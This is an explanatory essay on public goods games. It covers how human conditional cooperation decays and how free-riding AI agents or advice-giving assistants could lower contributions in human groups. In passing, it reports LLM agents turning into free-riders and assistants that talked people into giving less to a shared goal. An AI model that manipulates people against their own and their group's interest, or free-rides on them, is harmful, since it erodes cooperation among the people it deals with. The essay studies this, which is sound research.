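# How a few self-interested AI agents could change cooperation in human groups

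## The public goods game and the norms behind contributions

In economics, a public good is something that every member of a group can use, whether or not they helped provide it, such as street lighting or shared software. Because the group cannot exclude people who don't contribute, each member has a reason to leave contributing to the others. Economists and sociologists have long studied how groups of people cope with this problem. AI agents, which are programs that make decisions and act with little supervision, can now join such groups, and researchers have begun to test how their presence affects people's contributions.

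Suppose four small firms maintain a software library that all of them use. Each has 20 hours of programming time a month to spend on the library or on its own products. Three firms have their programmers fix bugs. The fourth uses an AI agent instructed to keep costs down, and the agent downloads every fix but never submits one. The library loses the fourth firm's work, and the other firms' programmers may carry on as before or cut back. If they cut back, they may also contribute less to their next shared project, even if their new partners have done nothing wrong. The question is how far a few such agents could change the way people cooperate.

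### What each player earns

Experimenters reduce situations like this to the public goods game. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave to students in Zurich, four players each receive 20 tokens, which they later exchange for money. Each decides privately how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, regardless of who filled it. Each player therefore gets back 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot:

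payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

If each player gives either everything or nothing, five outcomes are possible.

| Who contributes | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three give 20, one gives 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Two give 20, two give 0 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| One gives 20, three give 0 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
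| Nobody gives | – | 20 | 80 |

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount each player gets back from one token in the pot. It equals the multiplier divided by the number of players. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, while the other three players get 1.2 between them. The giver therefore loses 0.6, and the group as a whole gains 0.6. This is true whatever the others contribute, so a player who cares only about money does best by giving nothing. Four such players end with 20 tokens each, when they could have had 32 each by contributing everything.

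Individual and group interests conflict only when the return is within a certain range. If it were above 1, each player would gain by contributing. In a group of four, if it were below 0.25, the group would get back less than it contributed. Experiments use different returns between these limits. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) multiplied the pot by 1.5 for groups of four, a return of 0.375. The ten-player games in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) had a return of 0.3.

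Purely selfish players won't cooperate even if the game is repeated for a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, contributing can't affect later play, so they keep everything. Because they all expect this, contributing in the round before can't affect the last one, so they keep everything then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The table also shows that, in a group of four at this rate of return, contributors still earn more than they would if everyone stopped contributing when one member gives nothing, but not when two do. With one non-contributor, the other three end with 24 tokens each, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. With two, the remaining contributors end with only 16 each. These comparisons consider money alone, and people may still mind that a lone non-contributor ends with 44.

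Behaviour in public goods games seems to be related to cooperation outside them, even though a game with tokens is very different from a software library or a tax system. *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation* (Fehr and Schurtenberger, 2018) collects evidence of this link. Fishermen who contributed more in a laboratory public goods game also used shrimp traps with larger holes, which let the young shrimp escape. Ethiopian communities in which more people matched others' contributions in an experiment maintained their commons better.

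### Free-riders and conditional cooperators

Most people do not play as the selfish calculation predicts. To measure directly how they do play, Fischbacher and his co-authors had each of their 44 participants make an ordinary contribution and then fill in a table. Its 21 rows listed every possible average contribution by the other three members, from 0 to 20 tokens, and in each row the participant wrote what he or she would give in that case. A die then picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions, so any row could cost the participant real money. For example, if those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth member's table had a 5 in the row for 6, the pot held 23 tokens.

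In this method, a free-rider is a player who enters zero in all 21 rows, as 13 people did. A conditional cooperator is a player whose entries rise as the others' average rises, and 22 people, half the sample, were conditional cooperators. Six more raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and found that 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free-riders.

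If 23 percent of people are free-riders, about 65 percent of random groups of four will include at least one member who never gives. Contributions in human groups also usually fall over repeated rounds, even without AI agents. An AI agent that never gives should therefore be compared with the ordinary mix of people it might replace, because most groups do not consist of four willing contributors.

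### What people expect and what they think others demand

The usual explanation for matching others' contributions is a social norm, though scholars define the term in different ways. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), calls a rule a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it, provided they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule, and the normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it and perhaps will punish those who don't. A programmer at one of the three firms has an empirical expectation about the library if she believes the other firms will put in their hours, and a normative one if she believes they would hold it against her firm for not doing the same.

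Mutzner and his co-authors define a cooperation norm as a shared expectation of both what others contribute and what they think one should contribute. Fehr and Schurtenberger prefer a narrower definition, in which a norm is a commonly known standard of how group members ought to behave, regardless of how they actually behave.

How the norm is defined affects what would count as damage to it. Fehr and Schurtenberger find most support for a norm of conditional cooperation, which requires people to give at least as much as the others give on average. Under this norm, a person who cuts back after others have cut back is still complying. Contributions could therefore fall in a group with a free-riding agent even though people still follow the same norm. To show that the norm itself has changed, a researcher has to ask people what they think one ought to give.

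Fehr and Schurtenberger also write down how a norm could enter a player's calculation. Let *c\** be the contribution that the norm requires and *c* what the player gives. A player who falls short of the norm has the utility

utility = payoff − γ(*c* − *c\**)²

where γ (gamma) measures how much the player dislikes falling short. In the four-player game each token withheld earns 0.6, so a shortfall of *d* tokens brings in 0.6*d* and costs γ*d*² in discomfort. The best shortfall, taking *c\** as given, is 0.3/γ. With γ at 0.1 the player gives three tokens less than the norm requires; with γ at zero the player is a free-rider. The formula is a simple one, and nobody observes γ directly, but it shows how a person can respect a norm and still shade the contribution downward.

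Bicchieri's account puts more weight on how fragile this cooperation is. In a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but someone who accepts a norm of cooperation no longer wants to defect against a partner who cooperates. Mutual cooperation becomes stable, but so does mutual defection remain stable, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of an honest community. A single newcomer who cheats will meet hostility or exclusion, but if a large group of thieves moves in, residents stop expecting honesty, lose their reason to be honest themselves, and the norm probably dies.

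Neither account gives the number of violators needed to undermine a norm. Bicchieri requires only that a "sufficiently large" share of the population conform, lets people differ on what counts as sufficient, and treats the tolerable amount of deviance as an empirical question. In a group of four, one self-interested agent already makes up a quarter of the members.

An experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, tested which expectation people follow when the two conflict. The researchers told people dividing money with a stranger what earlier participants had done, what they had said one ought to do, or both. Each kind of information changed behaviour when given alone or when the two agreed. When the two conflicted, only the information about what others had done made a difference. A free-riding agent supplies that kind of information, because contributing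 nothing lowers the total that everyone sees. However, the experiment had no common pot or repeated rounds, so it only indirectly supports the worry that an agent's example could outweigh people's stated standards.

### Four ways AI enters a group

The phrase "an AI agent in the group" covers several arrangements, and a result from one need not hold in another.

A bot is a program that follows a fixed, simple rule. Mutzner and his co-authors put one bot in each group with three people for ten rounds. Depending on the condition, the bot gave its whole endowment every time, matched the group's previous average, or gave nothing. With this design, the experimenter knows exactly what the bot contributed and can present the same behaviour under a "human" or an "AI" label. But the bot cannot adapt, so a free-riding bot will keep giving nothing however the others respond.

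An LLM agent uses a large language model to make its choices, so it can react to what the other players do. Much of the evidence about such agents comes from games without people, in which each model plays for its own payoff. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), for instance, placed groups of LLM agents in a public goods game with sanctions and found that reasoning models became free-riders. Tests like this measure how an agent tends to play, but cannot measure how a human group would respond.

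The software firm's agent acts for an owner, so the tokens it keeps go to a person. Research on this kind of delegation has found mixed effects. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed, and that groups facing a shared loss were more likely to avoid it when members chose or programmed agents to play for them. It also cites work in which delegation made people more selfish or led them to cheat. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation, and that the outcome depends on the structure of the interaction, the agent's position in the group and the rules around it. These findings are good reason not to assume that an owner's agent will be selfish.

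A person can also take advice from an AI system and then make the decision alone. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, studied this case with 1,283 people in groups of about five. Each player had 10 tokens in each of five rounds, and the group had to collect an average of 6 per player to prevent a fictional flood. If the group fell short, everyone lost their remaining tokens with 80 percent probability. In the AI conditions, players made a first choice, chatted with an assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then confirmed or revised their choice. Assistants that argued for giving more raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that supplied excuses for giving less had a larger and much longer-lasting effect.

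In this game, unlike the linear one, contributing nothing is not always the selfish choice. If four players have given 6 tokens each, the fifth decides whether the group reaches its target. Giving 6 leaves that player with 4 tokens for certain, while giving nothing leaves 10 tokens with a 20 percent chance of keeping them, worth 2 on average. Advice to hold back could therefore hurt the person who took it. Møller and colleagues showed that an assistant can talk people out of contributing, which differs from an agent profiting by free-riding.

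In any of these arrangements, a self-interested agent is one whose choices raise its own or its owner's payoff at the group's expense. The term describes behaviour, not feelings.

### Three effects to keep apart

When such an agent joins people who have been cooperating, the simplest effect is the loss of one player's contribution. Suppose an agent that gives nothing replaces one of four full contributors in the four-player game, and the other three keep contributing in full. Each of those three earns 8 tokens less than before, the agent earns 12 more than the player it replaced, and the group's total drops from 128 to 116.

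The other members' response adds to this loss. Suppose that in the next round each of the three people gives 13 tokens, roughly the average of what the other three members gave before (20, 20 and 0). The pot then holds 39 tokens and pays 15.6 to each player. Each person ends with 22.6, and the agent's payoff drops from 44 to 35.6. The group's total falls by another 12.6 tokens to 103.4, a slightly larger drop than the agent's withholding caused. This illustration assumes that people match almost perfectly, but real groups also contain free-riders and people who keep giving whatever others do.

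The group total falls either way, so researchers need to count the people's contributions separately to tell these two effects apart. Players often get only aggregate feedback, meaning they see the total but not who gave what. A pot of 60 tokens then looks the same to them whether one member gave nothing or all four gave 15.

Spillover is a change in how people treat new partners because of what happened in an earlier interaction. It could persist after the agent has gone, and would affect people who never dealt with the agent. To look for lasting effects, Mutzner and his co-authors followed the group game with a single prisoner's dilemma, and asked participants how socially appropriate various contributions were and what they expected of others. The answers help to distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in the norm. The prisoner's dilemma measures spillover less exactly, because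 participants believed they were playing with a member of their previous group. Someone who defected might have been paying back a groupmate for low contributions. A clean measure of spillover requires a partner from outside the group, whom the participant has no reason to blame.

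## Why contributions fall even when most people are willing to give

People in a repeated public goods game usually give about half of their tokens at first and less in later rounds. The reason for this decline affects how much damage a selfish agent could do. If people give at first only because they misunderstand the game, contributions will collapse once they see that keeping tokens pays more, and an agent that gives nothing can at most make this happen sooner. If people cut back because others give less than they do, an agent that gives nothing will itself lead them to give less.

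### Learning, strategy and the restart

In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) tested two explanations for the decline that assume people are basically selfish. One is that players need several rounds to learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. The other is that they know this from the start but contribute at first to keep the others contributing. Giving nothing in round 1 would show the others that cooperation won't last, so a selfish player may earn more by contributing until shortly before the end.

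Andreoni had 70 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five, with 50 tokens each per round. Each token a player kept was worth one cent, and each token in the pot paid half a cent to every member of the group, a marginal per capita return of 0.5. Players got only aggregate feedback. Thirty players, the "partners", stayed in the same group throughout. A computer reshuffled the other 40, the "strangers", into new groups after every round.

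Strangers have little to gain from encouraging groupmates they probably won't see in the next round. If early giving were strategic, partners should have given more than strangers, but they gave less. The partners' average fell from 24.1 tokens in round 1 to 5.8 in round 10, while the strangers' average fell from 25.4 to 12.2. Later comparisons have mostly found no clear difference between fixed and reshuffled groups, and a few have found that partners give more, so the gap in Andreoni's data is not reliable. Still, strategy can hardly be the main reason for early giving if people with little to gain from it give about as much.

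To test the learning explanation, Andreoni surprised 35 of the students after their tenth round by telling them that they had finished early and would start another ten rounds. People who had learned to keep their tokens should have gone on keeping them. Instead, the partners' average returned to within 0.2 tokens of its level in round 1, and six of the 15 partners gave exactly what they had given then. The strangers' average also rose, from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but it had fallen to 5.3 by round 13, when Andreoni stopped the game.

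Only three fixed groups took part in the restart, which is weak evidence for a general claim, but the effect has appeared again since. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (2016), contributions rebounded in round 11 in all three control conditions. Andreoni also did not rule out a subtler kind of learning. Players may see that keeping tokens earns them more in a single round without working out the backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in a series of rounds. They would then have a reason to try cooperating again after a restart.

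Nine of the 30 partners contributed in the last round, giving 19.4 tokens on average. Five of those nine had given nothing in some earlier round, so they clearly knew they could keep their tokens. Andreoni suggested that groups might be trying to establish a norm and failing. A restart would give members of a fixed group another chance, whereas strangers have less power to enforce a norm and so less reason to try. In a later paper, which Fischbacher and Gächter quote, he attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness". On this account, people give in the hope that others will do the same, and withdraw when others disappoint them.

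A similar pattern appears over years, with much more at stake. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, typically of five people, repaid a shared loan in monthly instalments, and all its members lost access to further credit if the group failed to repay in full. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of the scheduled payment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month. When a new loan began, the share rose by 4.24 points. With each new loan, the rebound was larger, but the decline that followed was also faster.

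Sabin and his co-authors argue that if members had simply learned to free-ride, their payments would not rebound with a new loan after years in the same scheme. They attribute the decline to fading motivation and effort, and borrowers they interviewed described fellow members as "tired of paying". But the lender's staff reminded members of their joint responsibility before every new loan, so the rebound may owe as much to the reminder as to the fresh start. The lender also recorded only group payments, so it is hard to tell whether one member stopped paying or everyone paid a little less. And because the group had to reach a fixed total, a member who paid less could count on others to cover the gap, which is impossible in the linear game.

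### What people expect and what they then give

The frustration could have several sources. Free-riders could disappoint everyone else, people could grow more pessimistic about each other regardless of how others behave, or most people could be willing to match others' contributions only partly. Fischbacher and his co-authors had already seen signs of partial matching in their contribution tables. Only four of their 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly, and 11.9 percent of the entries by conditional cooperators were higher than the average they responded to. Fischbacher and his co-authors predicted that such people would pull each other's contributions down in a repeated game, but their own participants played only once.

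Fischbacher and Gächter then measured each part of the process. Each of their 140 students in Zurich filled in one contribution table and played ten ordinary rounds of the same four-player game, with the groups reshuffled at random each time. In every round, the students estimated what the other three would give on average, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then learned their group's total.

Half the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds, and comparing them gave little sign that playing taught people to free-ride. Fourteen people filled their tables with zeros before the ten rounds and 18 did so after them, and neither the slopes of the tables nor the average entries differed significantly between the two orders. Of the whole sample, 55 percent were conditional cooperators, 23 percent were free-riders, and 12 percent were "triangle contributors", who give more as others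 give more, up to a point, and then give less. The remaining 10 percent fitted none of these patterns.

Contributions fell in all six sessions. A linear fit falls from 7.7 tokens in round 1 to 2.0 in round 10. Participants' estimates of what others would give also fell, but contributions stayed below those estimates almost throughout.

To find out where the estimates came from, Fischbacher and Gächter fitted a rule to them:

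belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × previous belief

Here "belief" is what a player expects the other three to give on average in the coming round. The weight on what the others just gave is 0.415, and the weight on the player's previous belief is 0.569. The constant, 0.118, is too small to distinguish from zero. Suppose a player expected 10 tokens and the others gave 6 on average. The player's next belief is 0.118 + 2.49 + 5.69, or about 8.3, which is a little less than halfway from 10 to 6.

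The rule also implies that people expected less because they had seen others give less, not because they became pessimistic on their own. If a player expects the others to give 8 tokens and they do, the player's next belief is 7.99. Even without the constant, the two weights add up to 0.984, and shrinking by that factor for nine rounds would lower contributions by only 14 percent. Contributions actually fell by about 75 percent.

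A second rule summarises the contribution tables:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' contribution

The 0.956 is the number of tokens the average participant would give if the others gave nothing. The 0.425 is how much that contribution rises for each extra token the others give on average. For someone who exactly matched the others, these numbers would be 0 and 1. If everyone followed the average schedule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, a group starting at 8 tokens each would give 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, and would settle at about 1.7, where the schedule has each person give as much as the others.

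Real contributions fell more slowly than this, partly because beliefs lag behind what people see and partly because people gave more in the ten rounds than their tables indicated. Their estimated contribution was 0.242 times the table entry for their current belief, plus 0.666 times the belief itself, minus 0.473. Someone who expected 8 tokens from the others and had entered 4 in that row would give about 5.8. The tables predicted contributions better in the last five rounds than in the first five. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that people may have given extra early on to raise everyone's expectations, even though they would probably not meet the same group again.

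### Simulating the decline

Fischbacher and Gächter used these rules to simulate every participant, so that they could change one part of the process at a time. The simulations started from the real contributions and beliefs in round 1 and kept the same sequence of groups. Some simulated players matched their beliefs exactly. Some followed the participants' own tables, with the extra weight on beliefs seen in the ten rounds, and the rest followed an average schedule that was the same for everyone. The players either expected the others to repeat their last contribution or updated their beliefs by the measured rule.

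| How players contribute | What they expect | What happens to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Match their belief exactly | Others repeat their last contribution | Stay at about 8 tokens |
| Match their belief exactly | Measured belief rule | Stay level |
| Use participants' own tables | Others repeat their last contribution | Fall much faster than in the experiment |
| Use participants' own tables | Measured belief rule | Fall as in the experiment |
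| All use the average schedule | Others repeat their last contribution | Fall much faster at first, then level off |
| All use the average schedule | Measured belief rule | Fall nearly as in the experiment, then level off |

Perfect matchers keep contributions level under either way of forming beliefs. Contributions fall when the players instead follow people's measured willingness to give. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that the main cause is imperfect conditional cooperation, in which people follow others' contributions but give somewhat less. Differences between people matter little until the last few rounds, when the participants' own tables reproduce the continued fall but the average schedule does not.

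The simulation that uses the participants' own tables and the measured belief rule fits very well. Actual contributions rise by 1.002 tokens for each extra token it predicts. But its weights come from the same ten rounds it reproduces, so a good fit was easier to get than it would be for new groups. This problem has less effect on the finding that perfect matching holds contributions level, because that finding follows almost directly from the belief rule.

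Contributions would fall even without free-riders, though not as far. The average schedule appears to include the free-riders' zeros, which pull it down. Of the 140 tables, 32 contained only zeros. If the other 108 accounted for all of the average, their own schedule would be about 1.24 + 0.55 × others' contribution. A group that started at 8 tokens and followed this schedule exactly would drop to 5.6 in the next round and eventually settle at about 2.8, compared with 1.7 under the average schedule.

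Other experiments suggest that free-riders play a larger role in the decline. In an earlier version of their paper, Fischbacher and Gächter cite studies that put contributors and free-riders in separate groups. Contributions largely held steady in the groups without free-riders. But this sorting probably also brings together the people who match others' contributions most fully, so it may remove much of the imperfect matching along with the free-riding.

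A norm can decay in the same way without anyone rejecting it. In Fehr and Schurtenberger's formula, a player with γ = 0.1 gives three tokens less than the norm requires. If the norm is to match what the others gave last time, a group of such players who each start by giving 8 tokens will give 5 in the next round and 2 in the one after. Every member cares about the norm, but because each gives a little less than it requires, the norm falls every round.

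### Do people keep the same type?

This explanation assumes that people elsewhere fall into roughly the same types and that each person follows one rule throughout the game. The evidence for the first assumption is strong. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications of the contribution-table experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and tightened the definitions of the types because the replications had not all used the same criteria. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern, and free-riding was frequent. People who give a substantial amount whatever others do were very rare, so few groups can rely on a member to keep contributing when everyone else stops.

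It is much less certain whether individuals keep to one rule. Fischbacher and Gächter found a similar mix of types before and after the ten rounds, but each participant filled in only one table, so they were comparing different people. The overall mix can stay the same while individuals move between types. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) describes two other studies in which this happened. In one, almost two-thirds of participants changed type at some point over five rounds. In the other, which tested people three times over five months, nearly half did.

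Andreozzi and his co-authors asked 134 people in Trento to fill in a new table in each of ten rounds. In every round, participants played a two-person game with a randomly chosen partner. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer none, 50 or all of them to the other, who received three times the amount. The second player could respond to the first player's choice, so the table needed only three entries, one for each amount the first player could transfer. Participants filled in the table before they knew which role they would have.

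The researchers called people stable if the strategy they chose in round 1 was also the one they chose most often in the last five rounds. Of those who began as free-riders, 77.1 percent were stable, compared with 48.5 percent of imperfect conditional cooperators and 29.6 percent of those who began by matching exactly. The overall mix changed mostly because fewer people matched exactly and more transferred nothing whatever the other person did. Hardly anyone moved in the opposite direction.

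These results add a second cause of decline to the one in the simulations, which kept each player's table fixed for all ten rounds. Contributions can fall because people follow a fixed rule and learn that others are giving less, and also because people adopt a more selfish rule. Andreozzi and colleagues found that conditional cooperation became less likely from round to round, even after they accounted for changes in beliefs.

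Andreozzi and his co-authors lean towards self-interested learning as the reason people switch, meaning that people gradually find out that returning a favour to an anonymous partner earns them nothing. They think it less likely that cooperators switch because they discover that others are inclined to free-ride, whatever those others have done so far, because the half of participants who could see how their partners had filled in their tables switched no faster than the rest. They don't rule out a strategic motive, since participants in a small laboratory could meet again and had more reason to seem cooperative in early rounds. Being asked for a new table after each result may also have led people to rethink a rule that they would otherwise have kept.

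### The dispute over confusion

If much of the early giving comes from confusion, even the contribution tables could be misleading. A person who doesn't understand the payoffs may take cues from the others and fill in the same table as someone who wants to be fair. A game with computers can help distinguish confusion from fairness, because matching a computer's contribution benefits nobody.

The strongest case that contributions fall because of confusion comes from *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022). The experiment varied whether players could learn from their own earnings and whether they could respond to their groupmates' contributions. Contributions fell most when players saw their earnings, whether or not they had information about the others. Most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when they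 played with computers or answered direct questions, and more than half said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves.

This challenges Fischbacher and Gächter's interpretation, because their participants could work out their own earnings from the group total. A player who saw a low total learned both that others had given little and that contributing was a poor investment, and could have been responding to either by giving less in the next round. Fischbacher and Gächter had reason to think that their participants understood the game, since everyone had to answer ten control questions correctly before playing. Wang and co-authors, who also required correct answers before play, reported that only 2.5 to 4 percent of their participants misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*,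 replied that 74 percent of the people in one of the two experiments had got another comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. Some of them may have misread that question rather than misunderstood the game, but the result still shows that a perfect quiz score is weak proof of understanding.

Confusion alone doesn't explain why people respond to what their choices cost others. In an experiment by Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024), people were more likely to return a partner's cooperation when defecting would gain them less or cost the partner more. Random mistakes could produce part of this pattern, so the researchers had people play 64 different games and estimated each person's error rate separately from their concern for others. Most people put a clearly positive weight on the other player's earnings. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Preferences and the Variability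 of Conditional Cooperation*, reports that most people who moved second changed their strategy from one game to another. A person may therefore be a conditional cooperator in one game but not in another, and the share of conditional cooperators in a group with a different rate of return may not match the 55 percent found in Zurich.

Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. Players who had simply learned that giving doesn't pay should not have started giving again in Andreoni's restart, and the experiments with computers suggest that some apparent matching has nothing to do with fairness. The difference matters most after a selfish agent leaves a group. Conditional cooperators should give more if they see others doing so or expect them to, but people who have concluded from their own earnings that giving is a mistake would not have that reason to give more.

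## How much a few fixed free-riders should matter

If people partly match what others give, an agent that never gives will lower their contributions as well as withholding its own. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of this effect, which depends heavily on what the group would have done without the agent.

### A group with agents that always give zero

Suppose a group has *n* members, *m* of which are agents that give nothing in any round. The others are people, and each of them gave *c* tokens in the last round. From one person's point of view, the other *n* − 1 members consist of *n* − 1 − *m* people who gave *c* and *m* agents that gave zero. Their average contribution is therefore *c* × (*n* − 1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1). If each person expects that average again, and gives *a* tokens plus *k* tokens for every token expected, the contribution in the next round is

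*c′* = *a* + *k* × (*n* − 1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1) × *c*

In a group of four with one agent, the fraction is 2/3, because each person faces two other people and the agent.

The formula assumes that people are identical, that they expect the last round's average to repeat, and that they respond to the average rather than to particular members. It leaves out punishment and any attempt to encourage others by giving more. Without agents, it is the same as one of Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, in which contributions at first fall faster than in real groups.

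The table applies the formula to two kinds of people in groups of four. Perfect matchers give exactly what they expect from the others (*a* = 0, *k* = 1). The second kind follow the average schedule measured in Zurich (*a* = 0.956, *k* = 0.425). Both kinds start at 8 tokens, the average first contribution in Zurich.

| People | Agents in the group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
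|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect matchers | None | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Perfect matchers | One giving 0 | 8 | 5.33 | 3.56 | 2.37 | 0 |
| Perfect matchers | Two giving 0 | 8 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Perfect matchers | One giving 20 | 8 | 12 | 14.67 | 16.44 | 20 |
| Measured schedule | None | 8 | 4.36 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| Measured schedule | One giving 0 | 8 | 3.22 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.33 |
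| Measured schedule | Two giving 0 | 8 | 2.09 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Measured schedule | One giving 20 | 8 | 6.06 | 5.51 | 5.35 | 5.29 |

Among perfect matchers, a single free-riding agent eventually brings contributions to zero, even though nobody else wants to give less than the others do. In a group of four, contributions fall by a third each round, so they halve in about 1.7 rounds. In a group of 20, the decline is much slower because the agent is only one of the 19 members each person responds to. Contributions then take about 13 rounds to halve, and would still be 4.9 tokens in the last round of a ten-round game. With five agents among the 20, they would halve in 2.3 rounds. The speed of the decline therefore depends mainly on the agents' share of the group.

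People who follow the measured schedule give less and less with or without the agent. The agent lowers the level at which they settle from 1.66 tokens to 1.33, and they reach it sooner. With the agent, they are down to 1.87 tokens in round 3 instead of round 5. Fischbacher and Gächter likewise conclude that free-riders only speed up the decline.

Over a ten-round game without an agent, each perfect matcher gives 80 tokens and each person on the measured schedule gives 27.6. With one free-riding agent, the totals fall to 23.6 and 22.6, so the perfect matchers' advantage nearly disappears. Most of the loss among perfect matchers comes from the agent's effect on the three people. The pot loses 249 tokens, of which 80 are what a fourth matcher would have given and 169 are what the three people stop giving. Under the measured schedule, the pot loses only about 43 tokens, 15 of them because the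 three people give less.

A free-rider therefore does most damage where cooperation would otherwise have lasted. But not all lasting cooperation is equally exposed. In the long run, people settle at

*a* / (1 − *k* × (*n* − 1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1))

Three groups of four people could all hold steady at 8 tokens per person without an agent, yet respond differently to one. In the first group, people match what they expect the others to give on average. In the second, they give a fixed 0.8 tokens plus 0.9 for each token they expect the others to give on average. In the third, they give a fixed 4 tokens plus 0.5 for each expected token. If a free-riding agent replaces one person in each group, the remaining people end up giving nothing in the first group, 2 tokens each in the second (*k* = 0.9), and 6 each in the third (*k* = 0.5). An observer who saw only the steady 8 tokens could not tell these groups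 apart. Unconditional giving protects the third group, but Thöni and Volk's pooled data suggest that few people give much unconditionally.

Under the measured schedule, an agent that always gives 20 tokens raises the long-run level by 3.63 tokens, to 5.29. A free-riding agent lowers it by only 0.33, because ordinary people already end up giving close to zero.

### What the simple version gets wrong

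People revise their expectations more slowly than the formula assumes. If one of four group members is a free-riding agent and the other three are perfect matchers who follow Fischbacher and Gächter's measured belief rule, the matchers contribute 8, 6.9, 5.9 and 5.1 in the first four rounds and fall to 2.4 only in round 10. Under the simple formula, they reach that level in round 4. A real group might therefore seem to cooperate fairly well for several rounds after an agent joined, and a short experiment could underestimate the eventual loss.

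The measured schedule is an average that includes the 23 percent of people who never give, so a group of four in the table already contains almost one human free-rider, and the agent is an additional one. If the schedule leaves those people out, the agent lowers the long-run level from 2.8 tokens to 2.0, which is a larger drop than from 1.66 to 1.33 but still modest. The agent has no effect if it replaces someone who would have given nothing.

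A third complication is that always giving zero is not necessarily the selfish choice. With a return of 0.4, an agent that puts a token in the pot loses 0.6 at once. Three perfect matchers respond by giving one more token between them in the next round, then 0.67 and 0.44 in the two rounds after that. The agent gets back 0.4 of each extra token, which comes to 0.67 within two rounds, more than it lost. Among perfect matchers, an agent that maximised its own payoff over ten rounds would give all 20 tokens in each of the first eight rounds and nothing in the last two. Under the measured schedule, the same token brings back at most 0.24, so such an agent would never give. A self-interested agent that understood its group would therefore be least likely to free-ride in the groups that free-riding could hurt most. A bot programmed always to give zero, or an agent that looks only one round ahead,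 would free-ride in both kinds of group.

### Selfish members in human groups

Experiments with people broadly support the direction of these results. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014), in *One bad apple?*, first identified people as selfish or as conditional cooperators, then grouped them in different proportions. Groups with more selfish members did worse because the selfish members gave less and also led the conditional cooperators to give less. This second effect grew with the number of selfish members.

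An earlier draft, *One Bad Apple* (2009), describes the design in detail. The researchers had 102 people fill in contribution tables on one day and play 15 rounds in the laboratory on another, in fixed groups of three, with 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.5. The number of selfish members in a group ranged from none to three. Because the researchers had sorted people by their tables rather than by what they gave in the game, they could tell a selfish person from a conditional cooperator who had given up on a disappointing group. Studies that infer types from play often cannot make this distinction.

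The draft describes the harm as "gradual rather than all-or-nothing". This is milder than it would be with perfect matchers, whose contributions would halve every round if one member of a group of three were a fixed free-rider. Part of the reason is probably that the selfish people were not fixed free-riders. Their tables had shown little or no giving, but in the repeated game they gave something in about a third of their decisions, and all-selfish groups averaged around 5 tokens in the first round. A bot that never gives would therefore be worse for a group than the typical selfish person.

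Even groups of three conditional cooperators gave less over time. The draft attributes this to people reacting more strongly to disappointment than to pleasant surprise. Its estimates hardly support that explanation. Contributions fell by 0.067 tokens for each token the others gave below expectations, and rose by 0.054 for each token they gave above. Imperfect matching would explain the decline even if people reacted equally strongly to both.

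Half of the participants knew how many selfish people were in their group, but the draft and published versions of the study differ on whether this mattered. In the draft, conditional cooperators who knew they were grouped only with other conditional cooperators started at 16 tokens, compared with 9.5 for those who did not know. However, the first figure comes from only nine people in three groups. In the published version, the results do not depend on this information. If that is right, people responded mainly to what their groupmates did, as the formula assumes.

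### Which minority prevails

Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue that a minority's effect on a group depends on the incentives it creates for everyone else. A selfish minority can lead to an uncooperative outcome if its behaviour gives people who care about others a reason to act selfishly too. But a minority who care about others can also bring about cooperation by giving selfish people a reason to cooperate.

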